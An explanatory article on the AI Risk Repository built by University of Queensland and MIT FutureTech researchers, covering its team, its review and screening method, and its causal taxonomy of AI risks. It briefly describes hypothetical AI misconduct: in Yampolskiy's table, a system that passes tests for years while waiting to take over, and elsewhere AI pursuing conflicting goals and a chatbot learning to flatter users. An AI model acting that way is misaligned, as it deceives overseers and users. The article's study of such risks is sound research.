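# AI risk taxonomies and evidence synthesis at the University of Queensland

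## Who are the Queensland researchers, and what problem did they take on?

The AI Risk Repository is a free public database of other people's descriptions of how artificial intelligence might do harm. Behavioural scientists at the University of Queensland (UQ) in Brisbane built it with MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and released it in August 2024 with 777 entries. By March 2026 it contained 1,725 risks from 74 published lists and classification schemes, according to *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). The database has two systems for sorting risks, one by source and one by kind of harm.

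The researchers read and sort what others have written about AI risk, and ask experts and the public for their judgements. They don't train or test AI models. The group consists roughly of psychologists and people who review medical evidence, who have the skills for this work.

### The people and their institutions

Michael Noetel, an associate professor in UQ's School of Psychology, is the senior researcher on the Queensland side. He has degrees from the universities of Sydney and Queensland and, according to UQ, a doctorate from the Australian Catholic University. According to an older UQ biography, he started out in evidence synthesis and meta-analysis (the statistical pooling of results from many studies) in health, education and leadership. In his UQ staff profile, *Associate Professor Michael Noetel*, as of August 2026, he puts the risks from advanced AI first. He also chairs Effective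 Altruism Australia, part of a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where the evidence suggests they do most good. In *Michael Noetel*, a biographical note for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, he writes that he thinks AI is the most likely existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future) of the coming century.

Alexander Saeri, a social psychologist, directs the project. The University of Queensland holds his 2010 thesis on how Facebook users protect their privacy and his 2015 doctoral thesis on people who take collective action in conflicts that are not their own. He has also been a research fellow at BehaviourWorks Australia. According to the Behavioural Economics Team of the Australian Government, he worked there with government departments on behavioural insights and wrote a toolkit for scaling up behaviour-change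 programmes. Jess Graham, a researcher on the project, has an honours degree in psychological sciences from the University of Adelaide. Emily Grundy, who helped build the repository, has since left the core team.

Several of them also met at Ready Research. Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, have described it both as a group of volunteers doing behavioural science on pressing world problems and as a provider of research, training and communication services. The two descriptions probably refer to different parts of the organisation, which has a consulting team and a separate academic arm that Noetel leads from UQ.

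MIT FutureTech studies the technical and economic foundations of progress in computing. It is a joint venture of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and its digital economy institute. Neil Thompson, who has a doctorate in business and public policy, directs it. Peter Slattery, an information-systems researcher with a doctorate from the University of New South Wales, leads the project's engagement with outside users. FutureTech hosts the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which includes the repository and all the work that has grown out of it. On the initiative's *About Us* page, the team describes its core as based at both MIT FutureTech and UQ.

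Noetel, Saeri and Graham had worked together on AI before the repository came out. In *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (2024), they reported on a nationally representative survey from early that year. Four in five respondents considered preventing catastrophic AI risks as much a global priority as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The group repeated the survey in 2025 with 933 people. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reported that 94 per cent expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and 80 per cent would support a ten-year delay to advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

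Noetel calculated the 4,000 in that title by comparing forecasters' estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2100, between 2 and 12 per cent, with the risk of dying on a commercial flight, about 1 in 30 million. It did not come from survey respondents. The ratio depends heavily on how one converts a forecast for the century into a risk comparable with that of a flight. Noetel also uses the article for advocacy, arguing against the view of the Productivity Commission, the Australian Government's economic advisory body, that AI-specific regulation should be a last resort. Neither objection undermines the survey percentages, but they measure what people want from AI, not how dangerous it is.

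### How much of the work is Queensland's?

The two versions of *The AI Risk Repository* list different sets of UQ researchers. In the August 2024 preprint (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), only Graham and Noetel gave UQ as an affiliation. In the version that the journal *Patterns* published in March 2026, Saeri, Grundy, Graham and Noetel all did. Slattery is first author of both, but the corresponding author, who answers for the paper after publication, changed from Slattery to Noetel.

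| Author | Affiliations in 2024 | UQ in 2026? | Roles in the 2026 contribution statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Slattery | MIT FutureTech, Ready Research | No | Conception, method, data collection, analysis, first draft |
| Alexander Saeri | MIT FutureTech, Ready Research | Yes | Conception, method, data collection, analysis, first draft, administration |
| Emily Grundy | MIT FutureTech, Ready Research | Yes | Conception, method, data collection, analysis |
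| Jess Graham | UQ | Yes | Method, data collection, analysis |
| Michael Noetel | UQ, Ready Research | Yes | Conception, method, first draft, administration, supervision |
| Neil Thompson | MIT FutureTech | No | Conception, administration, supervision |
| Risto Uuk, James Dao, Soroush Pour, Stephen Casper | Future of Life Institute and KU Leuven (Uuk), Harmony Intelligence (Dao, Pour), MIT (Casper) | No | Supervision |

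The 2024 list probably understates Queensland's involvement. In March of that year, the survey article listed Saeri as a UQ research project manager. On the preprint five months later, he gave only MIT FutureTech and Ready Research as his affiliations, but Ready Research, at least in its academic form, was Noetel's group at UQ.

The contribution statement is better evidence of who did the work than the affiliations are. It names four people who collected and analysed the data, three of whom list UQ as an affiliation in the journal version. That fits Noetel's account for the Future of Life Institute, where he calls UQ one of two university partners and writes that he led Saeri and Graham, "who did the majority of the work". The statement doesn't quite confirm his account, because it doesn't record hours and it lists Slattery under every hands-on heading. Noetel's short note also leaves out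 both Slattery and Grundy. The statement isn't exhaustive either. In their methods section, Slattery and colleagues report that five authors extracted risks from documents and seven took part in the synthesis.

Later papers are no easier to divide between the University of Queensland and MIT, because a count by institution would include Saeri, Graham and Noetel twice. In its announcement of the group's expert survey, the University of Queensland (2026) lists these three as its own researchers and only Slattery and Thompson as MIT's. MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, describes the three as researchers at both places. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Team* (March 2026) lists all three in its core team of six, each with a double affiliation.

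*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, 2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, has the most detailed breakdown of who did what. Saeri did the formal analysis and curated the data, and Graham wrote the first draft. Saeri and Graham shared the software work and project administration. Noetel worked on the method, and Slattery and Thompson raised the money. Saeri lists MIT FutureTech as his affiliation, but UQ is also formally involved in this line of research. Noetel leads its *AI Risk Index*, a project on influential organisations' responses to AI risk that runs from 2024 to 2027. The project is funded by a subaward from MIT, which holds the main grant and passes part of it on.

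This looks like a joint project in which MIT provides the name and the grants and hosts the work, while people partly based in Queensland do a large share of the reading and sorting. Nobody outside the team can tell whether that share is more than half.

Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, paid for the repository. It has for years been one of the main private backers of research on catastrophic AI risk, and the authors state that it had no part in the design, analysis or reporting. They declare one potential conflict of interest. Dao and Pour work for Harmony Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI risks and so might gain if auditors adopt a long catalogue of things to evaluate. The authors say this did not influence the design, classifications or conclusions. The contribution statement lists Dao and Pour under supervision and editing, not data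 collection or analysis, which is somewhat reassuring. But if seven authors took part in the synthesis, at least one of the four in the table's last row must have been among them, and it is not clear which.

### One word for several risks, several words for one

By 2024, academics, companies and government bodies had drawn up many lists of AI risks, mostly without reference to one another, and they used terms inconsistently. Psychologists call this kind of confusion the jingle-jangle fallacy. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they are different because their names differ. Slattery and colleagues cite a 2019 article on the fallacy by Herbert Marsh and colleagues, who discuss "self-concept" and "self-efficacy", two terms for beliefs about oneself, and call the difference between them murky.

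The paper's standard AI example is "privacy", a word that covers several different risks in the repository. A language model may memorise personal details from its training data and repeat them to a stranger. A system may correctly infer something sensitive that a person never disclosed. An attacker may break into an AI system and steal data. A government may use AI to watch its population, which the repository files under malicious use rather than privacy. If two officials agree that privacy comes first, but one means models that leak personal data and the other means surveillance, they will ask for almost entirely different remedies. Jangle is less interesting but wastes more time. One list has an entry for "hallucination", another has "false or misleading information", and someone who merges the two may count the same failure twice.

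The group noticed a further difficulty only when it tried to combine the lists. Some authors sort risks by how they come about, and others by what they do to people. "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake" is a risk of the first kind, while "Noisy Training Data" is much narrower, and neither fits into the scheme used for the other. The repository therefore has two taxonomies instead of one.

Slattery and colleagues responded to the excess of AI risk classification schemes by adding two more, which is slightly awkward. To lessen this problem, they adapted existing schemes, changing them only where the material did not fit. They also kept each risk in its original author's terms, with quotations and page numbers, so that users who distrust a category can check the original wording. This makes the older lists comparable, though it can't make future authors use the new terms.

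Following the Society for Risk Analysis, the Queensland group defines an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with the development or deployment of AI. This covers both a chatbot recommending the wrong dose of a medicine and human extinction, because the definition sets no minimum likelihood or severity. In this work, a framework is a published document that sets out a structured list or classification of risks, or of measures against them. A taxonomy is the set of defined categories itself, such as the seven domains into which the repository sorts harms. The distinction matters mainly for counting, since the group drew on 74 frameworks and made two taxonomies to sort their contents.

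Evidence synthesis means combining many existing studies or documents using a method that the researchers state in advance and that others could repeat. The strictest common form is the systematic review. In medicine, reviewers fix a question, write down which studies will count, search for all of them, extract the same details from each and, where they can, pool the results. This procedure is meant to stop people from picking the studies they like. The Queensland and MIT researchers applied it to AI risk, including registering their plan in April 2024.

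Pooling drug trials gives a better estimate of whether a drug works because each trial is a measurement, but pooling AI risk frameworks doesn't show how often a harm happens. If twenty frameworks mention leaks of personal data, the repository gains at least twenty entries. Those entries show only that twenty authors have the same worry, and some of them have presumably read each other. The method can produce a fuller list of risks and a record of what earlier lists left out. The average framework touched on only 8 of the repository's 24 kinds of harm.

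### The main outputs, by date

- August 2024: the preprint and the first public database, with 777 risks from 43 frameworks.
- April 2025: by this point the database had taken in another 22 frameworks, from a round of updates that ran from May 2024 to March 2025.
- December 2025: Version 4 of the database, with nine more frameworks and about 200 new risk categories, as the team announced in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).
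- March 2026: the journal version in *Patterns*.
- June 2026: a survey in which 272 experts judged which of the risks matter most.
- November 2026: *Unmitigated?*, on the responses of the world's largest companies.

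## How were 1,725 risks collected and sorted?

Slattery and colleagues began collecting risks through a rapid systematic review, which shortens some steps of a systematic review to save time. In April 2024 they registered their protocol with the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers deposit their plans so that anyone can later compare them with what the researchers did. They planned to find AI risk frameworks, copy every risk into a spreadsheet, and develop a classification covering all of them.

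### The search and its limits

On 4 April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers, where researchers post papers that have not yet gone through peer review: arXiv, SSRN, Research Square, TechRxiv, medRxiv, bioRxiv and ChemRxiv. To count as a hit, a record needed at least one term from each of these groups:

- "artificial intelligence", "AI", "artificial general intelligence" or "AGI"
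- "framework", "review", or any word beginning with "taxonom"
- "risk", "harm" or "hazard"

In Scopus, the terms had to appear in the title, abstract or keywords. "Framework" and "review" are common words in academic abstracts, so most of the results were unrelated to classifying AI risks. The search produced 17,288 unique records, only 21 of which ended up in the repository. It would also have missed any paper that wrote of AI "safety" or "dangers" without using a word from the last group. Slattery and colleagues name "overview" as a search term, but the string they print doesn't include it.

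The team then excluded several kinds of document, mostly because it wanted broad classifications that cover many risks at once.

| Excluded | Reason | In the registered plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Book chapters, theses, commentaries, editorials, protocols | In pilot searches they added many records to screen but few relevant ones | Yes |
| Discussions of AI's impacts that name no specific risks | They contain nothing to classify | Yes |
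| Documents on one location, one industry or one tool, such as the image generator DALL-E | Too narrow | Yes |
| Documents that only cite or discuss other people's frameworks | The team wanted each risk from its original source | Yes |
| Documents not in English | Finding and translating them would have cost too much | Yes |
| Documents on a single category of risk, such as unfair decision-making | Too narrow | No, added later |
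| Documents on abstract sources of risk, or on how to assess risk | They don't classify specific risks | No, added later |

Registration exists partly to discourage late additions like the two at the bottom of the table, because researchers who have seen some of the results can choose criteria that keep the documents they like. Slattery and colleagues disclose both changes and explain that they wanted to keep only the most relevant documents. Neither change seems likely to favour one view of AI over another, but excluding documents on a single category of risk removes the specialist literature on, say, algorithmic bias and leaves documents that survey the whole field. If a kind of harm makes up only a small share of the database, generalists seldom list it, but specialists may still have written about it at length.

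### Screening with a model that learns

Two authors used titles and abstracts to decide which records to read in full. They practised on 23 randomly chosen records and agreed on 21. This is only weak evidence that they could identify relevant records consistently, because almost all random records are irrelevant, and two people who rejected everything would have agreed every time.

To avoid reading all 17,288 abstracts, the researchers used ASReview, an active learning program. The screener labels some records as relevant or irrelevant. A model learns from those labels and presents the unread record it ranks as most likely to be relevant. The screener labels that record, and the model updates its ranking. If this works, the relevant papers appear early and the screener can stop without reading the rest.

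The difficulty is knowing when to stop. Slattery and colleagues followed SAFE, a four-phase procedure that Boetje and van de Schoot published in 2024. In the first phase the two screeners labelled random records, 264 in total, to give the model something to learn from. In the second they worked through the model's ranking, each in a separate project. SAFE allows screeners to stop once they have met four conditions:

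1. They have come across all the key papers, a short list of documents they already know to be relevant, and marked them as such.
2. They have screened at least twice as many records as they expect to be relevant in the whole set. If one random record in a hundred is relevant, for example, a set of 17,288 should contain about 173 relevant ones, and the screeners must get through at least 346.
3. They have screened more than 10 per cent of the set, which here means at least 1,729 records.
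4. The last 50 records they looked at were all irrelevant.

Together, the four conditions are meant to catch 95 per cent of the relevant records. The team screened 7,945 records (46 per cent), far more than the minimum, and left the other 9,343 unscreened.

The screeners did not meet the condition about key papers, because only three of the four on their list had come up by the time they had rejected 50 records in a row. The model had ranked the fourth several thousand places further down. Slattery and colleagues blamed a bug in the model and moved on to the third phase of SAFE, which is to try a different model in case the first missed something.

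The first model was ASReview's default, which works from the words in a record and gives more weight to those that are rare in other records. The second used Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns text into numbers representing its meaning, together with a small neural network trained on the screeners' earlier labels. Using the second model, both screeners found the missing paper within the first two records they were shown.

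The procedure missed one of four known papers, but four are too few to estimate a miss rate. Even if it finds each relevant paper with a probability of 95 per cent, as intended, and misses are independent, it would miss at least one of the four about 19 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). It is more worrying that the screeners had just rejected 50 records in a row while a paper they knew to be relevant lay thousands of places below. A run of irrelevant records means only that there are no more papers the model can identify as relevant. The team noticed this miss because the paper was on a list of known papers, but nothing would have alerted them to a missed paper that nobody had thought of in advance.

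Switching models reduces that danger, since one model may correctly rank a paper that another gets wrong. As a further check, the fourth phase of SAFE, the team retrained the default model on a handful of records and used it to re-rank those the screeners had rejected. They looked through these again until they had seen 50 irrelevant ones in a row. One of the two screeners then read the remaining 91 documents in full. A second reader checked a tenth of them, about nine documents, and agreed on every one.

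### More suggestions than search results

The database search supplied 21 of the 43 documents behind the first release. Slattery and colleagues found 13 more by checking the reference lists of the documents they had and later work that cited them. Experts suggested the other nine after the team sent its preliminary list of documents to their authors and other specialists. Only one member of the team screened the candidates found through citations and experts.

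The team has kept asking for suggestions since then. It writes to each newly included document's authors, keeps a public form on its website, and picks up suggestions in conversation. By the journal version, it had received 122 recommendations and accepted 31, which brought the total to 74 frameworks. Of these, 40 came from suggestions and 21 from the database search.

That makes the repository less systematic than the word "review" implies, though probably more complete. But authors tend to recommend work from circles they know, and each author added to the list may recommend more work from the same circles. Two people who worked on the repository also wrote documents that were added later. Stephen Casper co-authored the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), and Risto Uuk is first author of a 2025 document. Neither addition looks improper, and leaving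 out the scientific report would have been odd, but they show how close the compilers are to the literature.

The recommendations are also the best available evidence of what the original search missed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) lists 13 additions from December 2024, six of which date from between 2018 and 2023, before the team ran its search. The repository also did not include a 2023 discussion paper by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until December 2025.

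The screening model may not have caused any of these omissions. Scopus and the preprint servers often lack government reports. *AGI Safety Literature Review*, a 2018 preprint, doesn't have "risk", "harm" or "hazard" in its title, so the search may have missed it.

Some of the additions also don't quite fit the exclusion rules. The team had decided to leave out documents on a single category of risk, but one addition classifies harms from AI to non-human animals and another covers only the malicious use of generative AI. Both inclusions are defensible, since malicious use accounts for three of the repository's 24 kinds of harm and AI can harm animals in many ways. Still, the reviewers seem to have applied the rule more loosely over time, or at least with more interest in filling gaps.

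### From documents to entries

For each risk, the extractors recorded in a spreadsheet the publication details, the page number, and the name and description of the risk's category and any subcategory. They tested the spreadsheet on randomly selected articles and revised it several times. Each then worked alone, and they met regularly to settle doubtful cases.

Slattery and colleagues keep to the original authors' words, a rule they take from grounded theory, a social science approach that asks researchers to draw their concepts from their material. This produces some odd entries. For example, the database lists "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift" as a risk, though the risk is presumably a lack of resilience.

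An entry can be a broad category, such as "Privacy risks", or a narrower one inside it, such as "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information". A document that divides its risks finely therefore contributes more entries than one that covers the same risks under a few headings.

The total also includes entries that the team couldn't use. Of the first 777, it discarded 43 because on closer reading they did not meet its definition of a risk. Another 65 were too vague to tell who or what causes the harm, whether it is deliberate, or when it happens. Two of the original 43 documents yielded no risks that the team could classify. By the spring of 2025 the database had 1,612 entries, and the team had assigned 1,409 of them, or 87 per cent, to a kind of harm.

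### Best-fit framework synthesis

The team sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis, a method that Carroll and colleagues described in 2011 and 2013. It combines two approaches. The first, thematic synthesis, groups similar entries until a structure emerges, which is slow with hundreds of entries. The second puts every entry into an existing classification, which is quick, but some entries don't fit.

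The researchers first choose the framework that best suits their purpose from those they have found. They then code the entries, assigning each to one of that framework's categories by the published definitions. Some entries won't fit. For instance, a classification of risks from language models may have no category for companies that release unsafe products because they are racing one another. The researchers set such entries aside and look for themes among them. If several concern races between companies, they may widen an existing category, add a new one, or rearrange the whole scheme. They then code the entries again with the revised version, and repeat this until the categories stop changing.

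Three authors did the coding. Each entry had one coder, who raised it with the team if it was doubtful. This saves time, but entries the coder doesn't raise get no second opinion.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that starting from an existing framework involves a trade-off. Researchers reach a coherent result sooner, but they inherit the framework creators' view of what matters and where one problem ends and the next begins. An author from a quite different tradition may find their risks filed under headings they would never have chosen.

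To limit the starting framework's influence, the team coded each risk by its exact wording. This helps only in part, because the categories still come largely from the framework and the wording only affects which one a risk goes into. A risk changes the categories only if it fits so badly that someone sets it aside.

The later growth of the database is a partial test of whether the scheme was complete. Between the first release and the spring of 2025, the number of entries more than doubled, while the number of kinds of harm went from 23 to 24 with the addition of multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact. This stability is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the scheme was nearly complete from the start. The coders put each risk into the single most relevant category, and if the categories are broad enough, almost any risk has a most relevant one, so a scheme that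 missed a kind of harm might look just as stable.

### Why one taxonomy wasn't enough

The method starts from a framework, but no single framework was enough because some authors sort risks by cause and others by harm. Slattery and colleagues place authors who ask how, when or why an AI system might cause harm, such as Critch and Russell (2023), at the high level, and authors who list the hazards and harms themselves, such as Solaiman and colleagues (2023), at the mid level.

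The high-level categories were also too vague to give people a shared understanding on their own. One of them, "Diffusion of responsibility", describes a failure that could lead to almost any of the harms on a mid-level list.

The team carried out the synthesis twice, once for each taxonomy. For the Causal Taxonomy, which classifies the source of a risk, it started from a 2016 scheme by Roman Yampolskiy. For the Domain Taxonomy, which classifies the kind of hazard or harm, it started from a 2022 scheme by Weidinger and colleagues. Both taxonomies apply to the same entries, so a user can combine them. For example, someone interested in toxic content can separate the entries in which developers train a model on such content before release from those in which a finished system shows it to users. A list of harms alone would put both under one heading, and they would be scattered among hundreds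 of unrelated risks if entries were sorted only by cause, since many other risks also arise before or after release.

### Four versions in sixteen months

The repository is what reviewers of medical evidence call a living review, meaning its authors keep adding to it after publication. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has released four versions.

| Version | Date | Frameworks added | Total frameworks | Total risks |
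|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 43 | 777 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | 56 | Over 1,000 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | 65 | 1,612 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | 74 | 1,725 |

Much of the rise in the number of risks comes from how finely the new documents divide their subject. The first 43 frameworks supplied about 18 entries each, while the nine added in April 2025 supplied around 600 in total, or more than 60 each.

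The MIT AI Risk Initiative announced about 200 new risk categories for Version 4, but the total rose by only 113, from 1,612 to 1,725. Rounding can't explain the whole gap. The team may have merged or removed some entries, or counted categories differently in the announcement. The gap hardly matters for most uses, but the spreadsheet is a better source for measuring growth.

The newer frameworks also reflect changes in AI. Version 4 added documents on robots and other AI systems with bodies, and on AI agents that run scientific experiments. Two other frameworks base their classifications on real incidents, one on 499 publicly reported cases and the other on 135 involving chatbots. Most AI risk frameworks rely more on argument and earlier literature, so these two connect the database somewhat more firmly to what has gone wrong in practice.

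According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, at least one reviewer checks each document suggested for an update against the inclusion rules, and the team records every acceptance and rejection in the public spreadsheet. Since Version 2, the risks in each accepted document have been extracted and coded by a single author, who passes unclear cases to the core team. Anyone can copy the result from Google Sheets or OneDrive, according to the Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*

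At the end of 2024, the team planned to publish an update every quarter of 2025, but it published only two. In the journal version, Slattery and colleagues plan two updates a year. In August 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative still listed the December 2025 version as the latest.

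## How does the Causal Taxonomy classify where a risk comes from?

For each risk, coders choose an entity (who or what causes it), an intent (whether the outcome was expected) and a timing (before or after people start using the AI). Slattery and colleagues developed this scheme from a smaller one that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, created to classify the ways an AI system could become dangerous.

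### Yampolskiy's eight pathways

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) classified pathways by two stages, before and after deployment, and four causes. Three causes are external: somebody acts on purpose, somebody makes a mistake, or something goes wrong in the system's environment. The fourth, which he labels "independently", is internal and occurs when the system changes itself. Slattery and colleagues use the 2016 workshop version of the paper.

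| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A programmer or even a janitor sabotages the software | A hacker reverses a medical AI's goal, so that it tries to maximise cancer cases |
| By mistake | Developers leave bugs in the code or give the system the wrong goals | The system misunderstands a spoken command |
| Environment | Researchers extract an unfriendly AI from an alien signal | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the system friendly |
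| Independently | A system that improves itself develops goals of its own | A system passes every test for years while waiting to take over |

Yampolskiy admits that the cosmic ray is very unlikely, but he includes it because the probability isn't zero. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), which applies his matrix to machine learning, describes the matrix as an attempt to cover every path to a dangerous system, regardless of likelihood or severity. Yampolskiy thinks the worst path is AI that somebody makes malevolent on purpose, because its designer can build in all the other faults too.

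He also warned that dangerous properties can enter a system at both stages and that most problems fit several categories, so he put each problem in the category where he thought it was most likely to occur.

Slattery and colleagues chose this matrix because it was simple, comprehensive, well defined and often cited. The last reason is weaker now, because the matrix fell from fifth most cited of their documents in 2024 to seventeenth by November 2025.

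### Three rounds of revision

Yampolskiy's list of causes combines who or what makes a system dangerous with whether anyone intended it to be dangerous. Slattery and colleagues separated the two before they coded anything. They classified cause as internal, external, both or unclear, and intent as intentional, unintentional, both, environmental or unclear. They also added "both" and "unclear" to timing.

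At this stage they treated everything under "independently" as unintentional. That suits a system that drifts off course while improving itself, but it hardly fits one that waits years to take over. Making intent a separate category let coders also record an AI that causes harm deliberately, which I think is the biggest departure from Yampolskiy's scheme. In the 2026 database, 52 per cent of the entries about AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones are coded as intentional.

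In the first round of revision, three authors coded a sample of risks. They replaced "cause" with "actor" because the cause of a risk seemed to include intent and timing as well. The options were now AI, human, other and ambiguous. The coders wanted "other" and "ambiguous" as separate options because some risks have a vague description, while others clearly involve something neither human nor AI, such as the aliens in one paper. They also moved "environmental" from intent to actor because they had used it only for risks without an actor.

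Two authors coded another set in the second round. Most of the clearly described risks fitted one of two main options in each category, so they merged everything else into "other". The resulting version allows 27 combinations, down from 80 in the original, and is much easier to use. However, "other" now covers risks with several causes, an unusual cause or no specified cause, so a harm that people and AI cause together gets the same code as one whose cause isn't specified.

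For the third round, the team asked four experts and potential users to review the scheme. One objected that "actor" confuses agents with tools, since people use guns to kill people but guns are not actors. The team changed the word to "entity". The new word doesn't really answer the objection, because the definition still refers to decisions and actions by an AI system. Another suggestion was to record how severe and probable each risk is, since both matter a great deal to policy, but the team left that for later. The team also rewrote the definitions of intent, which two coders had found too vague.

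### What the codes mean

| Category | Option | How the source presents the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A human decision or action causes it |
| | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes it |
| | Other | Something else causes it, or the cause is ambiguous |
| Intent | Intentional | It is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal |
| | Unintentional | It is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal |
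| | Other | It could be either, or the source doesn't make this clear |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | It occurs before deployment |
| | Post-deployment | It occurs after training and deployment |
| | Other | It could occur at either stage, or at no clear time |

Yampolskiy didn't define deployment. Slattery and colleagues take it to mean that end users are using the product, rather than just its developers.

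Coders record how a document presents a risk and do not investigate who is responsible for it, so two documents that describe the same event can get different codes.

Suppose a document describes someone using a language model to write fake news for political gain. A person decides to do it, so the entity is human. That person expects to mislead voters, so the intent is intentional. The model is already in use, so the timing is post-deployment. This matches Yampolskiy's pathway for deliberate harm after deployment. If the document only warned that language models may produce political falsehoods, a coder would probably choose AI as the entity and "other" for intent.

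When a document describes bias from incomplete training data, the choice of entity depends on the wording. Slattery and colleagues give the choice of poor training data as an example of a human cause, but they also describe an AI system "inadvertently developing biases" because its data were incomplete, which sounds like an AI cause. Both examples are unintentional. The intent is classified as intentional if the document describes developers deliberately building in a bias, and as "other" if it only mentions that AI may be unfair to some groups. Timing is also debatable, since the fault enters during training but harms people later. Of the entries on unfair discrimination, 71 per cent have AI as the entity and 13 per cent have humans, while 61 per cent are post-deployment and 16 per cent are pre-deployment.

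**Vulnerabilities in a software toolchain.** Programmers build language models with other people's software, and one source warns that this complex toolchain could bring threats to the model. Slattery and colleagues code the entity as "other" because either a human or an AI could exploit the toolchain. By the definitions, intent should also be "other", because the source doesn't distinguish an attack from an accident. For timing, "other" seems safer than "pre-deployment" because the source doesn't specify when the threat would do harm, even though programmers use the toolchain to build the model.

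Another source describes an AI system that could violate people's privacy through the data it collects, how it processes them, or what it infers from them. The entity is AI, and the intent is "other" because the violation could be expected or unexpected. The timing depends on whether the coder is thinking of data collected for training or of a finished product.

**Energy use.** A source that describes the electricity, cooling water and rare metals that generative models need gets "other" for timing, since both training and use consume them. Entity and intent are harder to code. The source describes models, which points to AI as the entity, but people decide to build the data centres. A company that trains a large model surely expects a large electricity bill, so the harm is intentional if "expected outcome" includes side effects that people foresee but don't want. Coders mostly haven't read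 the definition that way, and have marked 67 per cent of the entries on environmental harm as unintentional. More of these entries have AI as the entity (46 per cent) than humans (29 per cent).

### The distribution, and what changed after 2024

| Category | Option | August 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | 34% | 38% |
| | AI | 51% | 42% |
| | Other | 15% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | 35% | 35% |
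| | Unintentional | 37% | 35% |
| | Other | 27% | 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | 10% | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | 65% | 62% |
| | Other | 24% | 25% |

In the 2024 preprint, the most common combination was an AI system unintentionally causing harm after deployment, which accounted for 18 per cent of risks. That share has since fallen to 14 per cent. The most common combination is now humans intentionally causing harm after deployment, which rose from 17 to 18 per cent. The main change is therefore the drop in risks that sources attribute to AI. Slattery and colleagues still call these a majority, but they now make up 42 per cent of risks.

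They don't explain the shift. If the original entries kept their codes, and about the same proportion of new entries had enough detail to code, roughly 35 per cent of the new risks have AI as the entity and 41 per cent have humans. Some of the added documents fit this pattern. For example, a 2024 framework on the misuse of generative AI contributed only risks with a human cause, and a 2025 one on AI agents that do scientific work contributed none with an AI cause.

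But changes in subject explain less than two of the nine percentage points by which the AI share fell, with each kind of harm held at its 2026 split between humans and AI. The database now has proportionally fewer entries on false information, which is usually attributed to AI in the sources, and slightly more on malicious use, which is usually attributed to people. Both changes lower the AI share, but new entries on interactions between AI systems raise it.

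Most of the shift must therefore come from different codes for similar kinds of harm. Newer documents may word their risks differently, or coders may read them differently. The second explanation is quite plausible because each new document since late 2024 has had only one coder. The share of risks coded as "other" for all three of entity, intent and timing has also doubled, from 4 to 8 per cent, which could reflect vaguer documents or more cautious coders. The shift doesn't show that AI researchers as a whole have become more worried about people and less about machines.

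### Can one entity be the cause?

Slattery and colleagues cite *Engineering a Safer World* by Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and one of the best-known critics of looking for a single cause. Writers on systems safety, her field, argue that accidents arise from interactions between people, machines and organisations, and can happen even if every part works as designed. If so, naming one entity as the cause is misleading, and someone who acts on that classification may fix the wrong thing.

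In one example from the repository, Slattery and colleagues describe AI driving models that follow either American or Indian conventions for giving way to emergency vehicles. All of them move to clear a path, but together they block traffic in 77.5 per cent of scenarios. AI is a reasonable code for the entity, but no single system made the wrong decision. Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that a group of AIs may be dangerous even if each member is safe.

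The distribution also partly supports Leveson's side. Humans acting intentionally account for about 23 per cent of all risks, and humans acting unintentionally for only about 9 per cent. The pattern is reversed for AI, with about 20 per cent unintentional and 8 per cent intentional. But an AI's mistake often begins with someone who chose bad data, skipped a test or released a product too early. When a document describes only the AI's mistake, coders have to attribute the risk to AI, and the human carelessness behind it isn't counted.

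Slattery and colleagues answer that the code records which entity a source presents as the *main* cause, with "other" for ambiguous cases. I find this convincing as a defence of a catalogue, because coders can record a source's description without endorsing it. If they tried to work out every interaction behind 1,725 short descriptions, they would mostly be guessing, and users couldn't separate the literature's view from the coders'.

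This argument is less convincing as a defence of how people will read the results. The name "Causal Taxonomy" and the short definitions refer to what *causes* a risk, while the emphasis on how sources *present* it is in the longer notes. The "other" category doesn't help Leveson's readers much either, since it covers both interactions and vague descriptions. Half of the entries on people losing control over their own decisions have "other" as the entity. Some of those probably describe the kind of interaction she has in mind, but readers have to check the entries to find out.

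### Models that keep changing

The timing category suits products that developers finish before release, but many AI systems keep changing while people use them. A company may retrain a chatbot on its users' conversations, correcting one fault and introducing another. If users reward flattery and the next version flatters them more, the fault comes from training but arises after the first release. Under Slattery and colleagues' definition, this risk is post-deployment because end users already have the product, although the remedy is to change the training.

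A similar difficulty arises before release. If a company lets a model do real work for its own developers and the model damages something, the harm counts as pre-deployment because no outside user has the product yet. That may fit the definition, but it would mislead a regulator who takes "pre-deployment" to mean "still in the laboratory".

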